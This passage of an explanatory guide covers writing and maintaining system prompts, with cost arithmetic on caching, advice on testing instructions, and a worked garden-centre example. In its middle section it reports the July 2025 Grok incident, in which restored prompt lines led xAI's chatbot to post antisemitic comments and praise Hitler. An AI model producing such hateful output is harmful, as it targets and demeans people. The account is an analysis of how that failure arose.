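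Anthropic still adds strict rules where it considers them necessary. The Fable 5.1 prompt for its chat apps has a new section that forbids Claude from reproducing song lyrics, even a single chorus. Willison doubts it is a coincidence that this section appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company. Anthropic can do without a strict rule on when to search because an unnecessary search wastes only a few seconds, but copied lyrics might be used as evidence in court.

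For other rules, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team suggests asking how a well-intentioned person could misread the instruction, then rewording it until it is right every time. The garden centre could write "If a customer asks about an existing delivery, ask for the order number." The assistant would then still ask the nine customers for whom the question makes sense, but not the tenth.

### Instructions that caused a failure

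An instruction can also produce behaviour far worse than the fault it was meant to prevent. In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on the evening of 7 July had accidentally restored retired instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

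xAI tested the instructions by removing them and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human", keep the exchange engaging, and not repeat information already in the post. Part of the third line is an ordinary guardrail against dull replies. But a model that follows all three has good reason to answer a hateful post with another hateful post.

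These lines were probably not the only cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek concludes that Grok's training and the material it drew on probably contributed too. Ablation can show that a line helped cause a failure in one model, but not that it would do so in another.

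The case also shows why an operator needs a record of the instructions in use. Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompt history, so nobody could have found it by reading those prompts. xAI has since removed the old code and published the new prompt. The garden centre can protect itself more simply by saving the full prompt with each conversation and deleting retired lines from its software, since an old template might otherwise bring back last year's refund rules.

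### The price of 400 extra tokens

Suppose a large product adds 400 tokens of instructions, perhaps ten lines, and handles 100 million requests. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, the cost is

$$400 \times 100{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{8}{1{,}000{,}000} = 320{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

Caching can reduce this. The developer's servers store the processed beginning of the input and reuse it for later requests that begin with exactly the same text. The stored copy expires after a period without use. If a share $h$ of requests can use the cache, and a cached token costs a fraction $d$ of the normal price, the total becomes

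$$320{,}000 \times (1 - h + hd) \text{ dollars}$$

The table assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and ignores any extra charge for storing them.

| Requests that use the cache | 100 million requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | $320,000 | $320 |
| 90% | $60,800 | $61 |
| All | $32,000 | $32 |

The garden centre can probably ignore this cost. A large operator should put changing text as late in the prompt as possible, because the cache can't reuse anything after the first difference. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 gives the current date a few lines from the end, which Willison notes makes sense for caching. A reminder after the customer's latest message is harder to cache, so repeating an instruction there costs more than stating it once at the top.

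Formatting also adds to the cost. When Eliav wrote the same facts in several formats, headings and bold text took about 26 percent more tokens than plain lines, and tables took 37 percent more. Since neither format made models follow rules more consistently, a large operator might save money by writing its instructions in plain lines.

Reading 400 extra tokens causes little delay, but reasoning about them can take much longer. In the test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, the reasoning model o4-mini took 12 seconds to write a report with 10 required words and 436 seconds with 250. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, took between 9 and 13 seconds throughout. Ten ordinary instructions would add far less delay than 240 more required words, but a customer may notice the wait if the model has to work out which of two conflicting rules applies.

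### Repairs that never happen

Some instructions, like OpenAI's line about goblins, only hide a habit that the model still has. A line in Claude's Fable 5.1 prompt tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig calls it a "hot fix" because it seems to serve the same purpose, and suggests that either the habit was hard to remove in training or someone reported it too late. If the line is still in the prompt for the next generation of models, that would suggest Anthropic has not fixed the habit itself.

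xAI also used new instructions to limit faults soon after the Grok incident. As Willison (2025) reports, one told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, to stop it from giving its surname as Hitler. These were reasonable emergency measures, but Musk himself had run into the limits of prompting. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes his remark that he had spent hours on Grok's system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

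For a small business, an instruction may be the only fix until the developer releases a better model. The new model can then do worse with a prompt that suited the old one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive models from six families on judging whether a document answered a search query. In every family, newer models got some cases wrong that older ones had got right with the same prompt. A prompt with a detailed rubric usually led to more of these new errors than a simpler prompt. Detailed instructions may be more closely fitted to one model, though a comparison of two prompts is weak evidence for this.

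Switching to a new model is also a good time to delete old lines. Some never had any effect. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* compared two versions of its agent and found that an entire instruction, present in only one, changed nothing. But a line that looks redundant may still matter. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points in eight fairly small models, and deleting a duplicate still lowered compliance by 12 points. When two lines are similar, either one may be enough to maintain the behavior, so the operator should test removing both as well as each one alone.

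To allow such tests, the garden centre can record the failure each line is meant to prevent, the model that produced it, and some questions that triggered it. Where possible, a program should check the answers. Kutomanov cites a study by Harada and colleagues in which a language model judge passed 65.7 percent of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program that checked the same instructions passed only 21.3 percent.

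Rare failures need many more tests. If the assistant used to invent a refund policy in one of every 200 answers about refunds, 50 good answers without the instruction would prove very little, because a run like that would occur 78 percent of the time even at the old failure rate. With 600 answers, the chance of seeing no failure would fall to about 5 percent. The shop might still keep the instruction after 600 good answers, because at its volume a short line costs only a few dollars in tokens, and one invented refund could cost the price of a tree.
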